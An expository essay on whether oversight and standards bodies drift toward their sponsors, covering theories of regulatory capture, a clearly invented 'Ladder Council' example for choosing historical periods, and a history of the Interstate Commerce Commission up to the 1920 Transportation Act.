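# Do the stated purposes of oversight and standards bodies drift toward their sponsors?

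## Oversight bodies, their sponsors and the test for capture

An oversight body monitors how others behave and has some power to report, correct or punish that behaviour. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. A standards body writes technical rules for others to follow, such as how much pressure a boiler must withstand. An advisory body gives its judgement to whoever makes the decision. Many organisations do more than one of these jobs, and few can do any of them without relying on someone else for money, the appointment of their leaders, information, or access to whatever they examine. A body's sponsor is whoever it relies on for these things, which may be an industry, a single firm or a government. Its stated purpose is the one given in its founding document, statute, charter, tax filing or mission statement.

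House inspection has the same problem on a small scale. A buyer pays an inspector to look for damp and bad wiring, but the inspector's future work comes from the estate agent who made the recommendation. The buyer will purchase one house in ten years, while the agent sells forty a year and wants the sales to go through. The agent is therefore the sponsor that matters. Inspectors who promise on their websites to protect buyers may lose the agent's referrals if they take that promise too seriously.

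Purpose drift is a gradual movement of the stated purpose, the practice or both toward the sponsor's interests. People who complain of it often confuse four situations. In the first, only the stated purpose changes, as when the inspection firm's website now promises a smooth sale but the inspector still crawls under the floor. In the second, only the work changes, as when reports grow shorter and serious damp becomes "some moisture". In the third, both change. In the fourth, nothing has changed, because the agent set up the firm to produce reassuring reports and it was captured from the start.

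Each situation requires different evidence. Comparing old and new mission statements shows only whether the wording has changed, so detecting a change in practice requires examining decisions, budgets and reports. Neither method will show any change in a body that has served its sponsor from the start.

### Why a body might drift

Robert Michels, a sociologist who had held posts in the German Social Democratic Party, published the oldest of the main theories in 1911. He argued in *Oligarchy* that ten thousand members cannot meet, hear one another and decide, so they delegate. At first the delegate is an unpaid servant of the members, who can end the appointment at any moment. As the work grows complicated, the delegate becomes a salaried specialist whom the members no longer know enough to check or replace. *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, by Tolbert and Hiatt, traces the argument to its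 conclusion that once the leaders' incomes depend on the organisation's survival, they avoid anything that might provoke the state or the public into closing it. Sociologists call this result goal displacement.

The March of Dimes changed its stated purpose, but it did so openly and toward no sponsor in particular. This American movement spent some twenty years raising support for polio research. By the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, it had full-time staff and long contracts, and it took up birth defects instead of closing. Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy also has exceptions. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, kept two rival factions and a regular turnover of officers, and paid its officials little more than its members earned. Tolbert and Hiatt think it impossible to separate the effects of the union's various safeguards. Michels wrote about leaders and members,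 not outside funders. Applying his argument to drift toward sponsors requires the further assumption that a body's survival depends on its sponsor's goodwill.

Philip Selznick, another sociologist, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor river basin. Local interests were strong enough to obstruct it, so it handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers and their lobby, and gave their allies a place in its own policy-making. Selznick called this co-optation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into the leadership to avert a threat. The threat receded, but the outsiders gained influence over the agency's policy. The agency came to oppose other federal programmes that served poorer farmers,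 while continuing to use the language of grass-roots democracy.

*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) recounts how the book inspired scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle. The book's reading of the case is open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, finds the critical events in New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and domination.

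In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger builds until the legislature creates a commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised firms with good lawyers. The public and legislators then lose interest, leaving the regulated firms as the only group that still deals with the commission regularly. It begins to value precedent and avoiding conflict with them, and in old age it protects the industry's position. Bernstein drew on a railroad lawyer's 1892 forecast that the first federal commission would lean toward the railroads as it aged. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss point out that a forecast by an interested party does not show that the commission did so.

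The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. On this account, an agency can serve the industry from the start. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and an industry may use that power to obtain subsidies, shut out new competitors, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. It usually prefers barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because the cash would attract new firms that would take a share. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

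Stigler's explanation of why a democracy would put up with this comes from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the online magazine ProMarket (2021). A small group of producers can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while scattered consumers are uninformed and unorganised, so politicians respond to the producers. Stigler's article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

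Dependence on a funder is a simpler mechanism. The body's managers know that the funder can leave or pay less, so they avoid findings that might cost them the income, without anyone telling them to. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the US Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. It even let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

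Kwak is mainly interested in "cultural capture", which is influence without money, through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions. It works because regulators lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their own social circle. The psychology behind this is fairly solid. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players whom the experimenters had named "stars", in effect at random, received better offers in a bargaining game.

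The inference from platoons to regulators is weaker, and Kwak's evidence for it is circumstantial. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the same people often worked on both sides at different points in their careers. Kwak also describes a 2010 meeting at a large financial institution where an executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for a member of the new consumer protection bureau, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

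The six accounts imply different dates. Bernstein wrote about age directly, but most of the other entries below are inferred from the accounts' arguments, not forecasts stated in them.

| Account | When movement toward the sponsor should begin | What should set its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Michels | Once the body has grown and hired career officials | Size, and the leaders' years in office |
| Selznick | In the early years, while the body is looking for allies | The strength of its opponents |
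| Bernstein | After public attention fades, perhaps decades on | Age |
| Stigler | At the founding or before it | How well the industry organises |
| Dependence on a funder | When the sponsor becomes hard to replace | The sponsor's share of income, and renewal dates |
| Cultural capture (Kwak) | Once staff and sponsor mix regularly, or at once if the staff come from the industry | Contact and exchange of staff |

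A commission that favoured its industry in its first year therefore fits Stigler's theory and counts against Bernstein's. If a body became more lenient soon after one firm became its main funder, and stricter again when the firm left, that would suggest the funding influenced it. Slow drift is harder to interpret because a body's size, age and familiarity with its sponsors increase together.

### Why a body might hold to its purpose

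Staff may resist capture because they care about the job. Kwak contrasts the Environmental Protection Agency with the bank regulators because people who seek work at an environmental agency probably hold strong views about protecting the environment. Other scholars whom Kwak cites put less weight on conviction and more on career, good work and professional ethics. Expertise also helps. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three public-health agencies with the federal firearms bureau. The health agencies had built their own scientific competence and kept some independence from the industries they regulated, while the firearms bureau was far less independent of gun dealers. Expertise gives only limited protection, because an industry that influences a whole profession also influences the regulators who rely on that profession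 for advice.

Rival interests also push back. Stigler acknowledged that politics lets "powerful outsiders" into an industry's affairs. Small towns get television channels, for example, and railways struggle to abandon lines that lose money. Press coverage can rouse people who would otherwise stay unorganised. In 1980, after the contamination at Love Canal became national news, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections. American agencies must also publish proposed rules and invite comment, which lets weaker groups take part but does not oblige the agency to agree with them. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of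 it and made only some changes.

Courts can strike down a decision that lacks a legal or factual basis, and judges with life tenure have less to gain from an industry than regulators do. But a court acts only after the decision, and only if someone with standing sues. It may also side with the agency. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), a California cardholder challenged the bank's late fees under state law. During the case, the Comptroller's office proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which would prevent California from restricting them. Twenty-five states supported the cardholder, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won.

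Finally, a sponsor may need the body to be credible. An industry usually sets up an inspectorate because customers, insurers or legislators will not take its word, and a seal of approval that every product receives is worth little once outsiders notice. This gives the sponsor a reason to leave the inspectors alone, provided outsiders can tell when inspection is lax. Lax inspection is hard to hide when failures are quick and public, as with boiler explosions, but a sponsor can enjoy a reputation for independent oversight for years without much actual oversight when the harm is slow or disputed.

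Moss and Carpenter find little credible evidence of severe capture and suspect that such capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American federal agencies, which are subject to judicial review, public comment and press attention. A private body funded by one industry may have none of these safeguards, so the finding does not automatically apply to it.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as what happens when an industry intentionally acts to direct regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen in the law itself or in the way an agency applies it. Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out, but firms can also weaken regulation by getting an agency to enforce it feebly or interpret its own powers narrowly. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture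 and think it has been the more common kind in recent decades.

They also insist on degrees. Capture is weak when it reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation at all. It is strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Moss and Carpenter put this into a small formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η (eta) the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong if

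B − K − C < η

which is to say, if C is greater than B − K − η. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and η zero. A loss of 30 is then weak capture and a loss of 50 is strong. If the costs are 95, a loss of 10 is already strong, even though the industry has bent the rules only slightly. So the strength of capture is a different matter from how far the industry's influence reaches, and an agency that does much of what its industry wants may still be worth keeping.

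To claim capture, Carpenter and Moss want three things:

1. a model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They mainly criticize the habit, which they trace to Stigler, of inferring whom a regulation was meant to benefit from who gained by it. Stigler held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", and he applied this method to state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Railroads lost short-haul freight to trucks but had little to fear on long hauls, so they should have fought heavy trucks hardest in states where rail hauls were short. Stigler compared the states' weight limits with the number of trucks on farms, the average length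 of rail hauls and the quality of the roads. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had effects in the expected direction and together accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The pattern is consistent with railroad influence but does not show that railroads did anything to cause it. Stigler's better evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of payload if they served two or more railroad stations but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that difference.

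The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, saw a danger of tautology in such work, because every regulation redistributes income and a search for winners will always find some. Large firms, for instance, cope with costly rules more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that drug-safety rules and the 2010 bank reforms burden small firms more than large ones, even if they do good on balance. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter 2013) lists other innocent explanations, including ordinary representation and a coincidence of public and industry interests.

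Inferring capture from who benefits can mislead. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which spared existing stations new competition, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign in the record that broadcasters had pressed for it improperly. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision, to keep costs down and reception good.

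Carpenter and Moss admit that their strict test, which requires proof of intent, may lead them to miss real capture. They accept this risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The risk is considerable, though, because firms rarely write down that they mean to capture a regulator, and outsiders rarely see the files. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American case they think comes closest to meeting all three conditions, they call the proof of industry intent elusive.

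Cultural capture is the hardest kind of capture to establish under the test, which counts it only if firms deliberately set out to shape regulators' outlook. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that even the influence itself is hard to identify, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. Measurement may improve, as Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural Capture Among Regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and drew up 33 behavioural indicators of cultural capture. Their definition covers social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs with those of the firms they regulate, but it does not mention the intent that the test requires.

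Purpose drift is therefore the wider idea. A body can move toward its sponsor because its staff grew comfortable or its budget grew precarious, without anybody having planned it, and the people it was supposed to protect lose just as much. Whether a body moved and who moved it are separate matters, and the evidence for one can be good while the evidence for the other is poor. The same five questions apply to any body under suspicion:

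- **Who paid for it, and who appointed its leaders?** The answer identifies the sponsor, and there may be more than one, with opposed interests.
- **What did its stated purpose promise, and when did the wording change?** Without dated texts, a claim about changing words rests on memory.
- **What did the body do?** Its decisions, publications, refusals and spending show the practice, including practice that leaned toward the sponsor from the first year.
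- **Who pushed for the change?** Letters, minutes and testimony can show intent. A motive alone cannot.
- **What else could explain it?** A new law, a new government, a finished task, better science or a shortage of money may each produce the same movement with no help from the sponsor.

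## How historians divide an institution's life into periods

Anyone who claims that a body moved toward its sponsor is comparing the body at two different times, so the claim depends on which years count as "before" and which as "after". Historians call this division periodisation. A careless division can make a body appear to have drifted when it did not, or hide drift that took place, even when every figure is correct.

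### An invented example

Suppose some insurers set up a Ladder Council to write safety standards for ladders. Ladder manufacturers provide 10 per cent of its income in the first year, 15 per cent in year 10 and 40 per cent in year 20. At the start of year 21 they agree to pay a levy on every ladder they sell, which makes them the main funder, and by year 30 they provide 80 per cent. The Council also rewrites its purpose twice. The original purpose, "to protect people who use ladders", becomes "to promote the safe use of ladders" at the end of year 10 and "to support a safe and competitive ladder industry" at the start of year 26.

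To find out whether the Council's conduct also changed, a researcher counts the proposals for stricter rules that manufacturers opposed. The Council considered 40 of them in each decade. The table also includes a Scaffold Council, a similar body that considered the same number each decade and took 10 per cent of its income from industry throughout.

| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
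| Ladder Council: industry's share of income at the end of the decade | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Ladder Council: contested proposals adopted | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Scaffold Council: contested proposals adopted | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A critic of the Ladder Council divides its history at the end of year 10, when the word "protect" disappeared. The Council adopted 75 per cent of the contested proposals before then and 34 of 80 (42.5 per cent) afterwards. The critic concludes that the Council gave in to the manufacturers. A defender divides its history at the levy, because that is when the manufacturers became the main funder. The Council adopted 42 of 80 proposals (52.5 per cent) before the levy and 55 per cent after it. The defender concludes that industry money did no harm.

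Comparison with the Scaffold Council helps to settle the dispute. Its adoptions also collapsed in the second decade, though its funding had not changed, so most of the fall probably had a cause that both councils shared. Perhaps the building trade was in a slump and neither council wanted to add to anyone's costs. In the third decade the Scaffold Council recovered completely, but the Ladder Council did not. From before the levy to after it, the Scaffold Council's rate rose by 20 points, from 55 to 75 per cent, while the Ladder Council's rose by only 2.5 points. The critic was probably right that something had gone wrong, but dated it ten years too early.

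This is still only moderate evidence. If the two councils were equally willing to adopt such proposals, a gap of eight out of 40 would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen. The slump may have lasted longer in the ladder trade. A new director may have arrived in the same year as the levy, and the figures could not then separate their effects. Consumer groups that expect to lose may also stop submitting ambitious proposals, which would make the Council look better than it is. Even a much larger gap would not meet the three-part test for capture, because it would not show that the manufacturers did anything to cause it.

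### Choosing a boundary

A period is useful for testing causes if the conditions that matter stay roughly the same within it. *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis* (Falleti and Lynch 2009) illustrates this with an example borrowed from another scholar, in which a spark makes gunpowder explode only if the powder is dry enough. Similarly, a levy might have little effect on a council while newspapers are watching it and a large effect once reporters stop covering it. A researcher who treats those years as one period will find a moderate effect, which is too large for the years with press coverage and too small for the years without it.

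Falleti and Lynch raise a difficulty with this. Nobody can be sure which conditions matter until they have explained the outcome, so a researcher could pick whichever ones make the explanation work. They propose using theory to pick the relevant conditions "before the fact". For an oversight body, this means choosing the boundaries between periods, and writing down the reasons, before counting any decisions. A new statute, a new main payer, a new charter and a change of leadership are defensible boundaries because they leave dated records that someone who knows nothing about the outcome can find.

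The choice of period boundaries should depend on the theory being tested. If the suspected cause of drift is dependence on a funder, the boundary belongs where the funder changed. If it is cultural capture, a turnover of senior staff is a better boundary. Bernstein's life cycle is harder to test because it depends on age and fading public attention, neither of which has an obvious date. Testing it requires equal intervals or a yearly measure of attention, such as newspaper coverage.

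In 2001 the political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed four kinds of starting point for a period, which Falleti and Lynch summarise. The first is the institution's founding. Comparing the years before and after the founding can rule out the institution as the cause of a problem, for example if weak ladders were just as common before the Ladder Council existed. But a founding usually follows some crisis, which may explain the later years equally well. The Council also has no conduct from before its founding to compare with its later conduct, so this boundary can never reveal drift, although decisions from its first years can show whether it served its sponsor from the start.

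A second option is to start a new period at an important change within the institution, such as the levy. Anything that stayed the same before and after the change, like the wording of the law, cannot by itself explain why conduct changed. But the change may be an effect instead of a cause. Manufacturers might have offered the levy because the Council had already become friendly, and only its decisions in the years just before year 21 could show this.

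An outside shock, such as a slump or a famous accident, largely avoids that problem because neither the Council nor the manufacturers arranged it. If the Council kept up its standards through a slump, a later decline is less likely to be due to a lack of money. But shocks tend to change several things at once. A fatal accident brings press attention, lawsuits and perhaps a new law within months, so it is hard to tell which the Council responded to.

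Lieberman's last option is to start a new period when a rival cause changes. Suppose a long-serving director leaves in year 15 while funding hardly changes. If the adoption rate jumps, funding cannot be the whole explanation. If the rate doesn't change, the director probably mattered less than people thought. This is the most direct way to test one explanation against another, but it works only for rival causes the researcher has thought of, and the effects of a departure might take years to appear.

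All four strategies can mislead when several things change at different speeds. Falleti and Lynch describe Lynch's study of why some welfare states favour the elderly over children and working-age adults. Two moments of political choice mattered, but so did slow changes, including an ageing population and labour markets that were closing to the young. A history that began at one of those moments would have missed part of the cause. Falleti and Lynch accept that there may be no perfect set of periods. The Ladder Council has the same problem on a smaller scale. Industry's share of its income had been rising for twenty years before the levy, and manufacturers were already paying 40 per cent in some of those years. Comparing the periods before and after the levy may therefore understate the effect of their money.

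Two bodies do not need the same kind of boundary between periods. Falleti and Lynch suggest that, in studies of how countries became democracies, the right starting point may be a lost war for one country and a pact between rival elites for another. Similarly, a new period might begin for a public regulator when a new statute is passed, and for a private standards body when its funder changes.

### Four kinds of gradual change

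A boundary between periods is easiest to defend when it marks a visible event, but institutions can change a great deal without a dramatic break. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* opens with the example of the British House of Lords. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary members. None of these reforms abolished the chamber, but together they helped turn a stronghold of the aristocracy into a notable defender of civil liberties.

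Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of gradual change, including displacement, layering and conversion. In displacement, new rules replace old ones, as when market institutions slowly overtook state-run ones in China. In layering, new rules join the old ones and alter their effect. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private pensions beside them, hoping that the balance would shift. In conversion, people use the old rules for a new purpose. For example, the YMCA moved from a mainly religious mission to a broader community one when new leaders took over.

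The fourth type is drift through inaction, in which the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world does. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there. Mahoney and Thelen call this "drift", but it is much narrower than purpose drift, which may happen through any of the four types.

It is easy to attach one of these labels once the outcome is known. A researcher can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which records would show each type. At the Ladder Council they might be these:

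| Type | What might happen | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The Council withdraws its standard and adopts one that the manufacturers wrote | Old and new rulebooks, and drafts that show who wrote them |
| Layering | The strength test stays, but a new clause exempts cheap ladders | Amendments, and the share of ladders sold that escape the test |
| Drift through inaction | The test still assumes a user of 75 kilograms, although users have grown heavier | An unchanged rule, data on body weight, and shelved proposals to update it |
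| Conversion | The Council starts using its strength test mainly to keep out imports | An unchanged rule, and decisions that apply it differently after a certain date |

Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which type of change will occur, based on whether defenders of the existing rules have strong means of blocking change ("veto possibilities") and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

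| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift through inaction |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

When defenders are strong and the rules are exact, opponents can neither repeal a rule nor bend it, so they add something beside it. When defenders are strong but the rules are loose, opponents can let the rules decay, because defenders can veto changes but preventing decay takes active effort. When defenders are weak and the rules are exact, opponents may as well replace the rules. When defenders are weak and the rules are loose, opponents do not need to replace the rules because they can use them for other purposes.

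Inspectors and regulators usually have a lot of discretion over whom to visit, how hard to look and whether a fault deserves a warning or a fine. On Mahoney and Thelen's account, these bodies should therefore change mostly through conversion or through drift caused by inaction. Both leave the rules as they were, so a researcher who compares only charters and rulebooks would miss the change.

Some real cases are hard to place in the table's categories. One of Mahoney and Thelen's examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law. Its results have varied widely between presidents because some administrations enforced the same law much more vigorously than others. Mahoney and Thelen discuss this as a case of drift because neglect opens a gap between a rule and its enforcement. But they define drift as the result of a change in outside conditions,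 and here the change was in the agency's own leadership. Their definition of conversion, in which people apply unchanged rules in a new way, seems to fit at least as well. The distinction matters for oversight bodies because it separates an agency that failed to keep up with outside changes from one whose leaders chose to enforce the law less.

The theory does help explain motives. Mahoney and Thelen describe "parasitic" actors, who exploit an institution for private gain while relying on its continued existence. Their example is Kenya's system of land documents, where con men sold forged papers to people who trusted the real ones. Each fraud depended on that trust and undermined it. A manufacturer that wants the Ladder Council's seal on weak ladders is in a similar position.

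Change may also be an unintended by-product of quarrels about something else, and it does not always favour the powerful. Congress deliberately made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak in 1964, but its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world.

### Critical junctures

Other historians put more weight on short periods of open choice, called critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. "Short" is relative to the time that follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the next year. Critical junctures are also specific to an institution, so those of a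 standards body need not coincide with national crises.

Capoccia and Kelemen separate critical junctures from tipping points, which come at the end of a long build-up. Which term fits the Ladder Council's levy depends on what its board could have done in year 21. If the minutes show that a government grant was available and the board nearly took it, the levy was a critical juncture, and a few people's choice mattered. If the insurers had been leaving for years and nobody else would pay, the levy was a tipping point that completed a process under way since the beginning. To tell which it was, a historian has to ask what would have happened if the board had chosen differently, and needs evidence that it could have.

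Capoccia and Kelemen also stress power. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where drivers settle on one side of the road through many small accidents of habit. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that the side people drive on in much of continental Europe had more to do with an official rule that Paris adopted in 1794 and with Napoleon's conquests, which spread it. It is therefore worth looking first in a body's archive for the few people who were able to decide.

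Perhaps their most useful point is that an institution can reach a critical juncture, come close to transformation, and then return to what it was. Capoccia had earlier studied European democracies between the world wars, both some that survived their crises and some that collapsed, and this made it easier to see which decisions had mattered. A board that seriously considered a sponsor's offer and refused it is as informative as one that accepted.

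Capoccia's *When do institutions “bite”?* also focuses on stability. Capoccia grants that theories of gradual change have shown convincingly that such change is common, but argues that they make institutions look too easy to reshape. If a body's rules always give way to whoever pushes hardest, it is unclear what the rules themselves do. The theories also tend to assume that drift or conversion is going on beneath stable rules, which leaves little room for a rule that stays the same and keeps working. Whether a change counts as a transformation or an adjustment often depends on what the researcher takes the institution's core to be. Some would see the Ladder Council's first new purpose, "to promote the safe use of ladders", as a retreat from protecting people, and others as the same aim in different words.

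A determined researcher who has one label for changed rules and another for unchanged ones can find drift anywhere, which is a serious problem for claims of purpose drift. Researchers can avoid this by defining beforehand what would count as holding steady. For the Ladder Council, the standard might be an adoption rate within ten points of the Scaffold Council's in every decade. The Ladder Council met that standard for the first twenty years and failed it in the last ten.

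Capoccia also suggests two reasons why some institutions resist pressure from below. Their categories may be so well established that people disapprove of anyone who bends them, or those in charge may control when reform is discussed. Control over timing can help a sponsor as easily as a conscientious director, because whoever sets the agenda can delay a decision until the public has lost interest.

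### Common errors

The most common temptation is to choose the boundary that fits the story. Historians can rarely avoid this completely, because they usually know roughly how a body ended up before they read its files. But they can at least report whether their conclusion changes under other reasonable boundaries. If the critic or the defender of the Ladder Council had done this, they would have noticed that their conclusion depended on a single date.

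The bias from studying only notorious bodies is harder to correct. Suppose industry funds 100 bodies and government funds another 100, and ten of each end in scandal. Someone who reads only about the ten industry-funded scandals will find industry money behind every one, although the source of funding made no difference to the odds of scandal. Researchers often choose their cases without an agreed rule. The sociologist Colin Beck examined comparative studies of revolution published between 1970 and 2009 and found many different ways of selecting cases, only modest awareness of method and little convergence over time. Scholars of oversight bodies may do better, but they still tend toward the worst cases because scandals leave far more testimony and press coverage than competent work does.

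A new statement of purpose also doesn't prove that an institution's conduct changed. The Ladder Council adopted its most industry-friendly statement at the start of year 26. Suppose it adopted 11 of 20 contested proposals in the five years before that and 11 of 20 in the five years after. The new statement then made no visible difference. It may have described a change that had already happened, or a new communications officer may have reworded it to make it livelier.

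Finally, a change in the world can look like a change in the body. Fewer enforcement actions may mean that inspectors have grown lenient or that ladders have become safer, and only accident figures or independent tests can show which. A body's protection can also weaken while its rules stay the same. If users have grown heavier and the Ladder Council still tests for 75 kilograms, its standard protects them less than it used to. It then matters whether anyone proposed an update and, if so, who stopped it.

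## The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 to 1995

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate the railroads and abolished it in 1995. Marver Bernstein took it as the clearest example of his theory that commissions lose their zeal with age and end up protecting their industries. The example is difficult because Congress rewrote the commission's purpose several times. When the ICC began treating the railroads more favorably, it was sometimes following a new statute.

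### The 1887 Act and the courts

Many small towns in the 1880s had only one railroad, which could charge what it liked. A farmer might pay more to send grain fifty miles to a junction than a merchant paid to send it several hundred miles between cities with competing lines. Some states passed laws against this, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate traffic that crossed their borders. Farmers and commercial shippers took their complaint to Congress.

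The Act to Regulate Commerce had no preamble stating the commission's purpose, but its rules made it fairly clear. Rates had to be "reasonable and just". Railroads could not unfairly favour one customer or town, or charge more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line in similar circumstances. They could not form pools to divide traffic or revenue among competing lines. Five commissioners would hear complaints and order railroads to stop breaking the rules, but they needed a court to enforce an order.

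The courts soon took much of this away. Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) cites five Supreme Court decisions between 1892 and 1897 that hampered the commission. In the first, the Court let a grain merchant refuse to tell a grand jury about secret discounts. In the Maximum Rate Case of 1897, it held that the commission could condemn an existing rate but could not set a new one, so a railroad could replace an unlawful rate with one slightly lower. Another decision that year left the short-haul rule with little force by accepting competition at the distant city as an excuse for charging less there. By 1897 the commission protected shippers less than it had in 1887, although its members had fought the railroads in court.

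In December 1892, partway through these defeats, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president, Charles Perkins, not to seek the Act's repeal. Olney reasoned that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little. He expected it to come round to the railroads' view as it aged and to serve as "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Bernstein drew on this forecast. At most, it shows what one lawyer hoped his client would get out of the commission. Carpenter and Moss warn that it is only a prediction, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

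The letter also suggests that, five years after the Act, at least one railroad president still needed persuading not to seek repeal. That counts against the historian Gabriel Kolko's argument in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start, to protect themselves from competition. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, reports criticism of Kolko by Bradley and Donway, who found weak citations, misquotations and too much trust in statements that railroad men made under threat of legislation. A railroad that expects a law anyway has good reason to praise the mildest version. The ban on pools also counts against Kolko's argument, since pools were the railroads' own way of limiting competition.

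Economists have tried to settle the matter by examining who gained from the Act. In *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) reviews a study by Spann and Erickson, who found that short-haul rates fell after the Act while long-haul rates rose. Because the losses outweighed the gains, they concluded that Congress had acted for the railroads. Weingast replies that farmers had campaigned for cheaper short hauls and got them, and that nobody had claimed all consumers asked for the law. He also cites work by Thomas Ulen suggesting that long-haul rates might have risen anyway, because the railroads' price agreements held better as business recovered.

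The legal historian William Novak criticizes the capture thesis more broadly in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014). His *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (2023) describes the decades from Reconstruction to the New Deal as a period when Americans built agencies to control monopolies. This account fits the farmers and shippers behind the 1887 Act better than Kolko's does, but it doesn't rule out later capture.

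### Real power over rates, 1906 to 1917

Public pressure for tighter control led to the Hepburn Act of 1906 (Giocoli 2015). The act kept the standard of a just and reasonable rate, but it let the commission set the maximum a railroad could charge in future. It also extended the commission's authority to pipelines, express companies and sleeping cars. In effect, Congress kept the purpose of 1887 and gave the commission powers that the courts had found it lacked.

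The commission used them. In 1911 it refused the railroads' first general request for higher rates, and over the next few years it rejected most such requests or granted a small fraction. Wholesale prices started to climb steeply in 1916, yet the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918. According to Huntington, this was the only period in which the commission used its right to hire special counsel for general rate cases.

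Albro Martin thought this policy a disaster. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), he argued that the commission had denied the railroads the revenue they needed to attract capital, which left them unable to cope with wartime traffic. President Wilson took over the railroads at the end of 1917. *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy* (Revell, 2000) also traces the takeover to the collapse of service around New York harbour, where rival lines had each built their own terminals and would not share them.

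Martin's argument complicates any later charge of capture, because if rates had been too low to pay for track and locomotives, raising them helped shippers as well as shareholders. Even the 1887 rules on unequal rates were open to dispute. Giocoli thinks the best economic analysis of the time came from a minority of economists who argued that charging different rates for seemingly similar services was usually rational and efficient.

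### The Transportation Act of 1920

When Congress returned the railroads to private management in 1920, it gave the commission the new purpose of setting rates so that the industry as a whole would earn a "fair return upon the aggregate value" of its capital. Congress also gave it power over minimum rates, told it to plan the merger of the railroads into a few large systems, and let it approve the pools that the 1887 Act had banned. The commission seems to have had a hand in changing its own purpose. Historians whom Revell cites say that Edgar Clark, one of the commissioners, was probably the main author of the House version of the bill.

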